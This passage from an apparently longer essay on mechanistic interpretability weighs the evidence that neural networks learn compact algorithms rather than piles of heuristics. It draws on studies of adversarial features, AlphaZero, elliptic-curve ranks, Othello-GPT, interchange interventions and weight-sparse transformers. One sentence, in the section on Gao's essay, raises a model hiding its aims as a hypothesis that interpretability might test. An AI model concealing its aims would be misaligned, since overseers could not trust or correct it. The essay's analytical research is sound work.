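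To test whether classifiers use such features, the researchers took a training photograph, say of a dog, and chose another category at random, say "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier called the picture a cat, then labelled it "cat". The resulting training set looks mislabelled to people, but a new network trained only on these images performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It couldn't have learned to do this from what people see in the pictures, because a visible dog was no more likely to have one label than another. The invisible changes must therefore resemble something in real photographs of cats.

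These features are heuristics in the sense used here, since they make the right category more likely without guaranteeing it. The experiment shows that they exist and help, but not what they are. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit them, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. People may also be able to detect some of these features. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed the label a computer would give an adversarial image, and they did well above chance on most of the images.

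### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

People can learn some of a chess network's unfamiliar concepts once researchers have extracted them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its activity for directions that correspond to plans over several moves. They kept those that held information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that they could teach to another AI system through examples.

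Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built from these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if AlphaZero chose it.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke the opponent into moving a pawn to h6, then retreated to e3. A later queen sacrifice that would otherwise lose works with the pawn on h6. Provoking a pawn move is a familiar idea, but using it to prepare a slow, positional queen sacrifice seems to be new.

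Each grandmaster was given only 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the fourth one's improvement was a single puzzle. Nobody practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain could come from easier puzzles in the second round or from getting used to the format. The results are still encouraging, especially for the first player, who went from solving none to solving five out of 12. The grandmasters learned from examples, without written definitions of the concepts, so people can start using a concept before anyone can state it.

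### A formula that number theorists would recognise

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) describes a network that learned a concept people already had. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is 0 if it has finitely many solutions in fractions and at least 1 if it has infinitely many. Konda trained 50 small transformers to tell rank 0 from rank 1, using input derived from numbers called traces. For a prime p, the trace aₚ is usually p minus the number of solutions modulo p. The networks were about 99 per cent accurate.

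Number theorists estimate the rank with the Mestre–Nagao sum, which adds up the traces for all primes below a bound B, leaving out a few exceptional primes:

S = (1/log B) × sum of aₚ · log p / p

As B grows, S should approach ½ for rank 0 and −½ for rank 1. Konda examined one of the transformers and found that 20 of the 512 neurons in its last layer were enough to predict the rank. For three of the five most informative neurons, the weights on the primes closely followed log p / p.

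Konda emphasises a rank correlation of 0.997 between one neuron's weights and the Mestre–Nagao formula. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rank correlation compares only the order of the weights. For the 31 primes below 128, the simpler weights 1/p would have a rank correlation with the formula above 0.999. The ordinary correlation is more informative. It is 0.952 for the neuron and about 0.88 for 1/p, so the neuron seems closer to Mestre–Nagao than to 1/p.

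Several of the 20 neurons compute rough copies of the whole sum, with different thresholds and emphases, instead of dividing the formula between them. Because 17 of the 20 are active mainly for rank 0, the network identifies rank 1 largely from their inactivity. Together, the 20 neurons separate the two ranks better than the sum alone does. They could be described as many overlapping detectors or as one formula computed several times. The second description was possible only because mathematicians had already published the sum.

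### Readable rules that add up to an unreadable whole

In Llama-3-8B's arithmetic, individual rules with labels such as "result from 150 to 180" are easier to understand than the whole. We can't predict from the labels which sums the model will get wrong, because the answer depends on the total of many contributions of different sizes. Twenty yes-or-no rules can be active in about a million combinations, and understanding each rule separately isn't enough to know which combinations lead to a wrong answer.

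Even an exact algorithm can become unreadable if it is written out in too much detail. In the three-bit adder, replacing each p and g with the digits it stands for turns c₃ into seven checks, such as "a₂, a₁, a₀ and b₀ are all 1". The last carry in an n-bit adder becomes 2ⁿ − 1 checks, or about 18 billion billion for 64 bits. Each check is simple, but nobody could understand the list without knowing the rule that generates it.

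Any list of rules counts as an algorithm under the broad definition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, since a computer can work through it. Even a table of answers counts. The criterion of a short generating program is stricter, because the program has to be much shorter than the list it prints. A table of random answers fails, because a program that prints it has to contain nearly the whole table. Llama-3-8B's heuristics are a mixed case. A few waves can generate all ten last-digit rules, such as "the result ends in 5", but no short program is known for the division neurons that respond to small sets of unrelated numbers.

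The program also has to generate the rules the network actually has. Three loops can print all the Othello patterns, but the pattern neurons that researchers found in Othello-GPT didn't cover every pattern. A program that reproduced these gaps would be longer, and if the gaps were irregular, it might be nearly as long as the list of rules.

Failing to find a short program that generates a list doesn't prove that none exists, because no general method can find the shortest program for every list. Before Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, the weights of their modular addition network would have seemed to have no short program.

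## Which experiments can tell an algorithm from a collection of heuristics?

Many overlapping rules in a network may be one algorithm carried out in parallel, as in the three-bit adder, so inspecting neurons can't settle the question. Researchers need experiments in which a clean algorithm and a bag of heuristics would give different results.

### Accuracy beyond the training range

The simplest experiment is to train a network on one range of inputs and test it on another. The rule for adding two numbers doesn't change when the numbers get longer, so a network that has learned the rule should still work on longer numbers, perhaps with a few more errors. Heuristics that cover only particular ranges should fail outside them.

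Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, trained small language models on addition and then gave them longer numbers. Qwen3-0.6B trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, and got these percentages of sums right:

| Version of Qwen3-0.6B | Up to 20 digits | 21 or 22 digits | 23 or 24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With extra features for numbers | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
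| With a label for each digit's column | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

A constant chance of error at each digit would not produce the sudden drop in the first row. But the drop doesn't show that the ordinary version had no rule for adding. The column labels contain no information about carrying, yet they raised accuracy on 21 or 22 digits from zero to 73 per cent, so the ordinary version probably failed partly because it had trouble lining up the digits.

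Barman and colleagues also gave larger models a written rule for adding digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of five-digit sums right and 39 per cent of 35-digit sums. With a constant chance of error per digit, its accuracy would have fallen to 48 per cent, so most of the decline is what we would expect from a model that follows the rule but sometimes makes mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero between the same lengths, while the same calculation gives 25 per cent.

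Correct answers were no better as evidence. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct sequence of steps.

### Kripke's puzzle about addition

A network can be tested on only a finite number of longer sums. Barman and colleagues connect this to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and you answer "125" when someone asks for 68 + 57. A sceptic replies that by "plus" you have always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers is their sum if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum you have done fits both rules, so your past use of "plus" doesn't show that the answer is 125 rather than 5.

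Barman and colleagues argue that a network's training examples play the role that a person's past use of a rule plays in Kripke's argument. Testing on longer sums adds more cases, but infinitely many quus-like rules still match addition on every tested case and differ from it elsewhere. Kripke's answer was that an extension of a rule is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting its members. Barman and colleagues object that a network under test isn't part of such a practice and is only compared with a fixed list of judgements about fixed cases.

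They then tested whether a network with good representations of numbers follows the rule of addition. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on numbers of up to 15 digits and probed it at the point where it begins its answer. After ordinary training, the probe read the last digit of each operand with 87 and 98 per cent accuracy, but the last digit of the sum with only 12.7 per cent, against 10 per cent by guessing. A second version had additional training that rewarded it for representing features such as digits and carries, and the probe read the sum's last digit with 84.8 per cent accuracy. This version got 97.7 per cent of sums right within the training range, 26.7 per cent with 16 or 17 digits, and 0.1 per cent with 18 or 19.

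The conclusion that good representations aren't enough is reasonable, but the probe used only numbers below 1,000, so it can't show that the network represented 18-digit numbers well. Barman and colleagues accept that longer sums test both representing long numbers and adding them. The probe also seems to miss some information. The ordinary version got 94 per cent of sums right within its training range although the probe could hardly find the last digit, so the network must hold that digit in another form or work it out later.

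Kripke's puzzle is about what behaviour can show, but researchers can also look inside a network. A network that computed quus would need some component that reacts to numbers of 57 or more, which researchers could search for. Even a complete description of the weights would leave part of the puzzle unsolved. We could use it to work out the network's answer to a 40-digit sum, but not whether a wrong answer is a mistake in adding or the correct result of some other rule.

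### The pattern of errors

An algorithm with occasional random errors should produce mistakes that are scattered or increase with the number of steps. Heuristics should fail where cues conflict, as when Sasaki and colleagues' models compared quantities whose numbers and units suggested opposite answers. To tell the two apart, researchers first need to know what pattern of mistakes random errors would produce.

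Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to predict the next turn in taxi routes through Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection from the models' activations.

A model's legal next moves in a game are weak evidence that it uses an algorithm rather than a collection of heuristics. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

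Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, a network should allow the same continuations after both. If the routes lead to different states, it should identify continuations that are legal after only one of them. They also replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones, like detours, and checked whether it still produced a valid sequence. They ran the same tests on two Othello networks. All figures are percentages.

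| Training data | Same state, same continuations | Different states told apart | Valid with a 10% chance of a detour at each move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest taxi routes | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Random walks in Manhattan | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Othello championship games | 0 | 27 | 5 |
| Random Othello games | 98 | 100 | 97 |

The first column is a strict measure because Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single disagreement as failure. If each continuation had 50 turns, a disagreement on one turn in 2,000 would cause about half the pairs to fail. The network trained on random walks could therefore have a good map and make rare mistakes.

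A second experiment showed that the network's errors were not just random slips. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from 6,400 of the network's routes, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They then took correct routes and added random errors at the same rate as the network's. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one.

These tests can show that a network keeps track of the state consistently, but not whether it does so with an algorithm or with many heuristics. For example, neuron studies suggest that Othello-GPT, the network trained on random Othello games, works out the board with many local rules.

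### What a network extrapolates by

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested networks on new tasks instead of longer inputs. They trained a network further on a few examples, then checked its outputs on other inputs. Many functions fit a few examples, so these outputs show which inputs the network treats as similar.

Vafa and colleagues' main case was planetary motion. Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the geometry of ellipses, and Newton later derived those paths from a law of force. The team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance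 between them.

The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of solar systems. It found a different law for each sample, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

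The experiment shows that the network did not organise its knowledge around Newton's law, but two of its features weaken the case that the network used heuristics. Symbolic regression returns some formula even when the predictions are mostly noise, so five strange formulas need not mean five rules. The simulated planets also didn't pull on one another, so each followed an exact ellipse. A network that fitted ellipses would be using a short, general and exact method that doesn't involve force, and it would fail this test too. Using two bodies of similar mass gave no better results. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the reason for the failure remains unclear.

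Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When networks learned a new task from a few examples, they tended to treat different boards as alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This shortcut is sensible for a network trained only to predict legal moves. These networks were also less accurate than Othello-GPT, with only about 90 per cent of their top predictions being legal.

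### Selective ablation

Ablating the components behind one rule in a bag of heuristics should lower accuracy only on the inputs the rule covers, and only partly if other rules cover them too. Removing a step from an algorithm should make the model fail on every input that needs the step. Nikankin and colleagues found partial, targeted damage in Llama-3-8B, but the three-bit adder would show the same pattern.

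After a component is ablated, a network's wrong answers can be more informative than its drop in accuracy. If the network adds digit by digit, removing the carry step should make it answer 55 to 27 + 38, whereas overlapping rules give no obvious reason to expect 55 rather than 64 or 75. But ablation can mislead by putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the component's role.

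### Readable quantities that a network doesn't use

Interchange interventions avoid some of this by replacing an internal value with one from another input, and they most directly test a proposed intermediate step. *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) used this kind of swap on a task where probe results had suggested an algorithm.

They trained three ten-layer transformers to find one digit of a number in another base. The network reads a number N from 0 to 999, a base B from 2 to 30, and a position D, counted from 0 on the right. The answer is

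digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the steps are 16¹ = 16, then 255/16 = 15.94, then 15, and finally 15 mod 16 = 15. On combinations of numbers and bases that the networks had not seen in training, they got 99.83 per cent right on average.

Linear probes could recover every step. The token for D comes after N and B in the input, so the network can gather information about all three there. At that token, the probes recovered Bᴰ almost perfectly in the first layer (R² of 1.00) and N/Bᴰ very well by layer 2 (0.96). They recovered the answer near the end, at the positions where the network writes its output (0.94). A linear fit to the raw values of N, B and D reached an R² of at most 0.50 for any of these quantities. These results suggested that the network works through the formula.

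Darade and Thorat then tested whether the output positions used what the probes had found at the D token. They replaced only what those positions read from that token with what they would have read for another input. If the token passes on the rounded quotient, 15 in the example, then replacing N = 255 with N = 100 should change the answer to 6. Instead:

- When the other input differed only in N, the answer never changed.
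- When it differed only in B, the answer never changed.
- When it differed only in D, the answer switched to the other input's answer in 99.84 per cent of cases.

The D token therefore passed on no information that mattered except D. Consistent with this, accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent when the output positions were blocked from attending to the D token from layer 4 onwards, but fell to 35 per cent when the block began at layer 1. A reduced version of each network, with only about a fifth of the attention links, still got 93.4 per cent right. In these reduced networks, N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate routes.

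Probes could also read some of the unused quantities nearly as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. Random layers mix their inputs in many ways, and some of the mixtures happen to be close to N/Bᴰ. Training made several quantities easier to read, but a good probe score alone did not show that the network had learned to compute a quantity for a purpose.

Darade and Thorat ruled out one place and one route for computing the formula, but they don't claim that the networks have no algorithm. They did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, and the networks could be computing the formula there.

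### When swaps succeed too easily

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, Feucht and colleagues' swaps changed answers as predicted, so the model uses the sum they found. But whether a swap succeeds also depends on the map that links the network's activity to the algorithm's variables. Most studies allow only linear maps, which pick out directions in the running state. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with maps of unlimited complexity, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild conditions. One condition is that different inputs produce different activity, which lets a complicated map identify the input and run the algorithm itself.

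The same paper tested language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Models with random weights can't do this, but complicated maps still reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on these models. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough. High accuracy is therefore informative only if the map is simple, and nobody has a principled way to decide how simple it must be.

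### Rebuilding the network from its rules

Another test is to write down the discovered rules, build a program or network from them alone, and compare it with the original. Cammarata and colleagues' hand-written curve detectors are a good example. A short program should be able to reproduce the outputs of a network that uses a clean algorithm, including its mistakes, whereas a network that uses many heuristics should require a long list of rules. Keeping a small set of trained neurons, as Nikankin and colleagues did, is a weaker test because the trained weights may contain structure that the rules leave out.

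A rebuilt model can match a network fairly well on average and still be wrong. The Clock formula did this for a Pizza network. Sasaki and colleagues' exact rule also matched fairly well until they looked only at close comparisons. Comparing a rebuilt model with the network is most useful on inputs where rival explanations predict different outputs.

### Gradual or sudden appearance in training

A network can learn heuristics one at a time, each adding a little accuracy, but most steps of an algorithm are useless until the others are in place. Sudden improvement during training therefore seems to favour an algorithm. Small networks that learned modular addition improved suddenly, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B accumulated heuristics gradually.

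Neither a sudden jump in accuracy nor smooth improvement reliably shows whether a network has learned an algorithm or a collection of heuristics. The circuit for modular addition was growing long before accuracy jumped. The scoring method can also create a jump. If a network gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it gets 3 per cent of whole answers right, and at 90 per cent per digit it gets 59 per cent. Conversely, a model that learns many separate algorithms, each suddenly but at different times, would improve smoothly on average.

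### Several explanations for one network

All these tests check whether an explanation fits, but more than one may fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, if it is the only one the evidence allows. They trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

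They found explanations that conflicted at every stage:

- Several circuits within one network reproduced its behaviour perfectly.
- The neurons of a single circuit had several consistent interpretations.
- Different algorithms passed every interchange intervention.
- A single algorithm passed them at several different places in the network.

These networks are tiny, and a larger task offers more inputs on which rival algorithms could behave differently. But researchers can't list all the candidate algorithms in a large model, so they usually test a few and don't know which others would have passed. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control the network. Being able to predict or control the network isn't enough to show whether it really uses an algorithm.

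Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying it. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the task. If both networks use the same algorithm, each network's internal activity should be about as similar to the other network's as to its own variants'. The score is near 1 if the two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variants.

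The researchers calibrated the method on a task for which they knew the algorithms: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six solutions as transformers, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 variants of each. All got at least 96 per cent right. Pairs of variants of the same solution scored high, pairs of different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting solution averaged 0.01. On the sentence task about John and Mary, models from the same family (GPT-2 or Pythia) also scored much higher with one another than with the other family, which agrees with earlier circuit studies.

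The method distinguished between solutions that could not be told apart by their accuracy. But it depends on knowing which components matter, and two networks with the same collection of heuristics would presumably pass the test as easily as two with the same algorithm.

### Combining the tests

No single test can settle the question, but some combinations of tests give much stronger evidence than others. Good accuracy on unseen inputs together with successful probes is weak evidence, because Darade and Thorat's networks had both and didn't pass the quotients on. A strong case would have a simple map to a proposed variable, swaps that produce the predicted wrong answers, and a program built from the proposed rules that matches the network on inputs where rival explanations disagree. The work on modular addition comes closest to this standard, though researchers still dispute whether some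 of the networks use the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

| Test | A clean algorithm predicts | A bag of heuristics predicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy beyond the training range | Little or slow decline | Sudden failure | Weak alone, because long inputs may be hard to represent and success covers only the cases tested |
| Pattern of errors | Scattered slips, or more with more steps | Failures where cues conflict | Useful when compared with random errors at the same rate |
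| Extrapolation on a new task | Answers that depend on the true state | Answers that depend on shortcuts | Useful, but a different exact algorithm can also fail |
| Selective ablation | Predictable wrong answers | Partial damage to inputs the rule covers | Weak if it measures only accuracy, better if it predicts the wrong answer |
| Interchange interventions | The output changes as the algorithm would | Swaps fail, or work only for some inputs | Strong with a simple map, almost worthless with an unlimited one |
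| Rebuilding from the rules | A short program matches, mistakes included | Only a long list matches | Strong on inputs where rival explanations disagree |
| Appearance in training | Sudden | Gradual | Weakest, because each can look like the other |

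## Do findings on small, clean tasks mislead about large models?

The modular addition networks that come closest to meeting these tests are tiny, and researchers chose the task. Such set-ups are called toy tasks. Even if every claim about these networks is correct, they could mislead us about large language models, because several features of toy tasks make a clean result more likely.

Researchers choose modular addition partly because it has a short solution that they can recognise. Nobody knows a short procedure for telling cats from dogs or predicting the next word of a novel, so a network trained to do those things may contain no clean algorithm. The modular addition data also include every possible input, so researchers can test an explanation on all of them. The network has nothing else to learn, whereas a language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks. The clearest training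 runs also get the most attention. The Clock algorithm became the standard example, although the Clock and Pizza algorithms together describe only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained.

This makes the findings on modular addition a poor sample, but it doesn't make them wrong. A researcher who studied only tasks like this would find mostly algorithms, even if large models contained very few.

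### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied methods that had worked on small models to Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. The model had to answer questions with four options labelled A to D. This meant knowing which answer was right and then naming its letter. The paper studied only the second step, which has a short solution. Small models can't do it. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about chance, compared with 68 per cent for the large one.

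Forty-five of the model's 5,200 attention heads and neuron layers accounted for most of the direct effect on the answer. When the researchers copied the activity of all 45 from one question into another, the model usually gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

The most interesting of these components were the "correct letter" heads. If the third answer is right, earlier heads pass information about it to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads then attend to the third of the four labels and raise the logit of "C". The information they use to match the answer with its label fits into three dimensions, and discarding the other dimensions did not harm their performance. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that these three dimensions encode "Nth item in a list", and tested this by changing the prompts.

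| Change to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|
| Different punctuation between answers, or no introduction | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B, P | The three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss |
| Numbers as labels | Chinchilla did badly, and these heads seemed not to contribute |

So the guess was partly right, as the heads use something general about position and something specific to the letters A to D. Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever answer was right, and most of the 13 neuron layers among the 45 components favoured one or two letters. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that a general ability can be spread over components that generalise and components that don't. They studied only six subjects in which Chinchilla did especially well, and left out how it knows the answers, so they found this mixture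 in what should have been the tidiest part of the problem.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions along which its activity varies most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket still open. The networks learned something close to a known, human-written algorithm for this task. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the second finds the most recent open bracket at the right depth.

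Friedman and colleagues then reduced the information that the second layer uses for this search to four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have kept coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones. Anyone who studied only the simplified version would have thought the network relied on a crude rule.

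Another simplification had the opposite effect: it made the network look more general than it was. Friedman and colleagues changed the second layer to attend only to its highest-scoring position, as a programmer might write it. On nesting deeper than any in training, the original network got about 75 per cent right, and the simplified version did slightly better.

They also trained larger models on Java code and tested them on other programming languages. Simplified versions of these models again matched the originals less well on the other languages than on Java. The gap was larger for closing brackets and repeated names, which seem to need an exact procedure, than for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

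One likely cause is that networks represent some features more strongly than others. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates a case where keeping two dimensions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but a hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

Tools that replace a network's neurons with more readable units can mislead in a similar way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of replacement that Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the replacement could match the model's outputs while turning a circuit with several steps into a sum of single-step ones, which made an algorithm look like a collection of shortcuts. The direct route from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found could therefore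 be partly a product of their tool. The two-step route is less open to this doubt because they also tested it in the model itself.

### A general case against looking for mechanisms

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that researchers should expect this kind of trouble because large networks are complex systems. They compare them to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracing molecules. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If the short version captured everything, nobody would need the large model, so any compression loses rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

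Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past interpretability work. The Chinchilla study took months and only partly explained the behaviour it examined. In March 2025, Google DeepMind gave lower priority to its work on sparse autoencoders, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons and steering those, an approach that Hendrycks helped develop.

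The argument from size is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of one behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B's 28 addition neurons are a tiny part of it, and a model could contain thousands of compact procedures and still be impossible to summarise. The argument about rare cases is stronger, and Friedman and colleagues' results support it. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the Chinchilla components did worse when the format changed "just slightly", but they did worse with new labels and not with new punctuation.

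### When a toy network has too much room

Toy tasks can also make networks look messier than necessary. The team that found Othello-GPT's local rules suspected that the network was too large for its game, since a network of that size can learn chess, which has vastly more possible games. Othello-GPT has about 16 neurons for each pattern that makes a move legal, so it can store the patterns separately. A language model has far more to learn relative to its size, so it may have to learn shorter methods.

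A smaller Othello network would not necessarily learn a cleaner algorithm, because removing neurons doesn't add the layers it would need to replay the game. It might instead use each neuron for several rules, which would make the network harder to interpret without shortening its method. The team proposed training networks of different sizes to see how their features change.

### Hypotheses that carried over, and some that didn't

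Toy tasks are easier to defend as a source of hypotheses about large models than as a representative sample of what those models do. Elhage and colleagues described "induction heads" in transformers with only two layers and no neurons. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Friedman and colleagues found evidence of one in their model trained on Java code, where it helped the model repeat names, and other researchers have linked these heads to language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Researchers have also found the circles that networks use for modular addition in language models' representations of numbers.

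Whole procedures found in small models have carried over less well to large ones. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by ordinary base-10 addition, although they are modular addition problems. When Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, the attention heads that Lieberum and colleagues studied look at the answer labels. The researchers had thought the model might instead attach each label to the text of its answer and then look up the text, much as an induction head would.

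### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, looked for clean circuits without restricting training to a toy task. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few places, which made the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

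They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two next tokens, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each choice, they looked for the smallest circuit that did the task well when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another is positive for one type of mark and negative for the other, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

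Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.15, the circuit works on a list of ten tokens, where one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the circuit predicts one closing bracket instead of two.

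Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the whole sparse model made it. Dense models of similar ability made it too, so studying the sparse model revealed an unexpected weakness in ordinary ones. Sparse training made the circuit compact and readable, but the circuit is still a heuristic rather than an exact method.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The findings are also subject to selection effects, because the team wrote the tasks by hand and chose the three circuits they studied closely "for their apparent simplicity". In another experiment, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with maps that translate activity between the two. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type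 of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in the one other task they report.

Drori, in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple stories and also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the circuits did not always work the way the models did. Drori extracted them using sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit can get these right by using Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the extracted circuits chose the wrong one. The method even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which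 sentences about men had to end in "is" and sentences about women in "when".

Drori blames the circuit-extraction method, not sparse training. Drori also set the removed parts to zero rather than to their average values, which made the circuits smaller and may have made them less faithful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead, and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have an interpretable role, unlike those in dense models. This is encouraging for sparse training, but it also means that sparse models differ from ordinary ones in the property under dispute.

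### The argument for seeking full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, first author on the OpenAI study, defends the search for complete explanations. Gao argues that knowing a model's mechanism can separate hypotheses that observing its behaviour can't, for example about whether it is hiding its aims. Gao also argues that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and that a method is more likely to keep working if people know why it works. Gao's next goal would be a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. The recurring parts of that model would then help researchers understand a larger model. On this view, small models are useful as steps towards large ones, even if they are unrepresentative.

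Gao concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest available tests. Researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because the resulting papers would look no more impressive than earlier ones. This is another reason published circuits may look cleaner than they are.

A commenter on the essay objects that AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. To answer even one question about a network with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. The objection is a strong argument against expecting certainty, but small models could still teach researchers what to look for in large ones.

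### What researchers can infer from a toy result

A toy result can prove that something is possible. The Clock shows that ordinary training can produce an exact procedure that nobody programmed, and Othello-GPT shows that a network can use many local rules even when the rules can be stated briefly. Toy tasks also let researchers check their tools against a known answer. Failures on these checks are more informative than successes, because researchers have little reason to trust a tool on a large model if it hides a multi-step circuit in a toy one, while a tool that recovers the Clock may still fail on a network that does thousands of other things.

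Results on toy tasks don't show how common clean algorithms are in large models. Estimating that requires a sample of behaviours that researchers didn't choose for their simplicity, with the failures reported too. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of how often their method gave satisfying insight is a rare example, though it reflects the method as much as the model. For any particular behaviour, the evidence has to come from the large model itself and should include tests on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, such as Drori's sentences about two people of the same gender.

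## Does training favour compact algorithms or accumulated heuristics?

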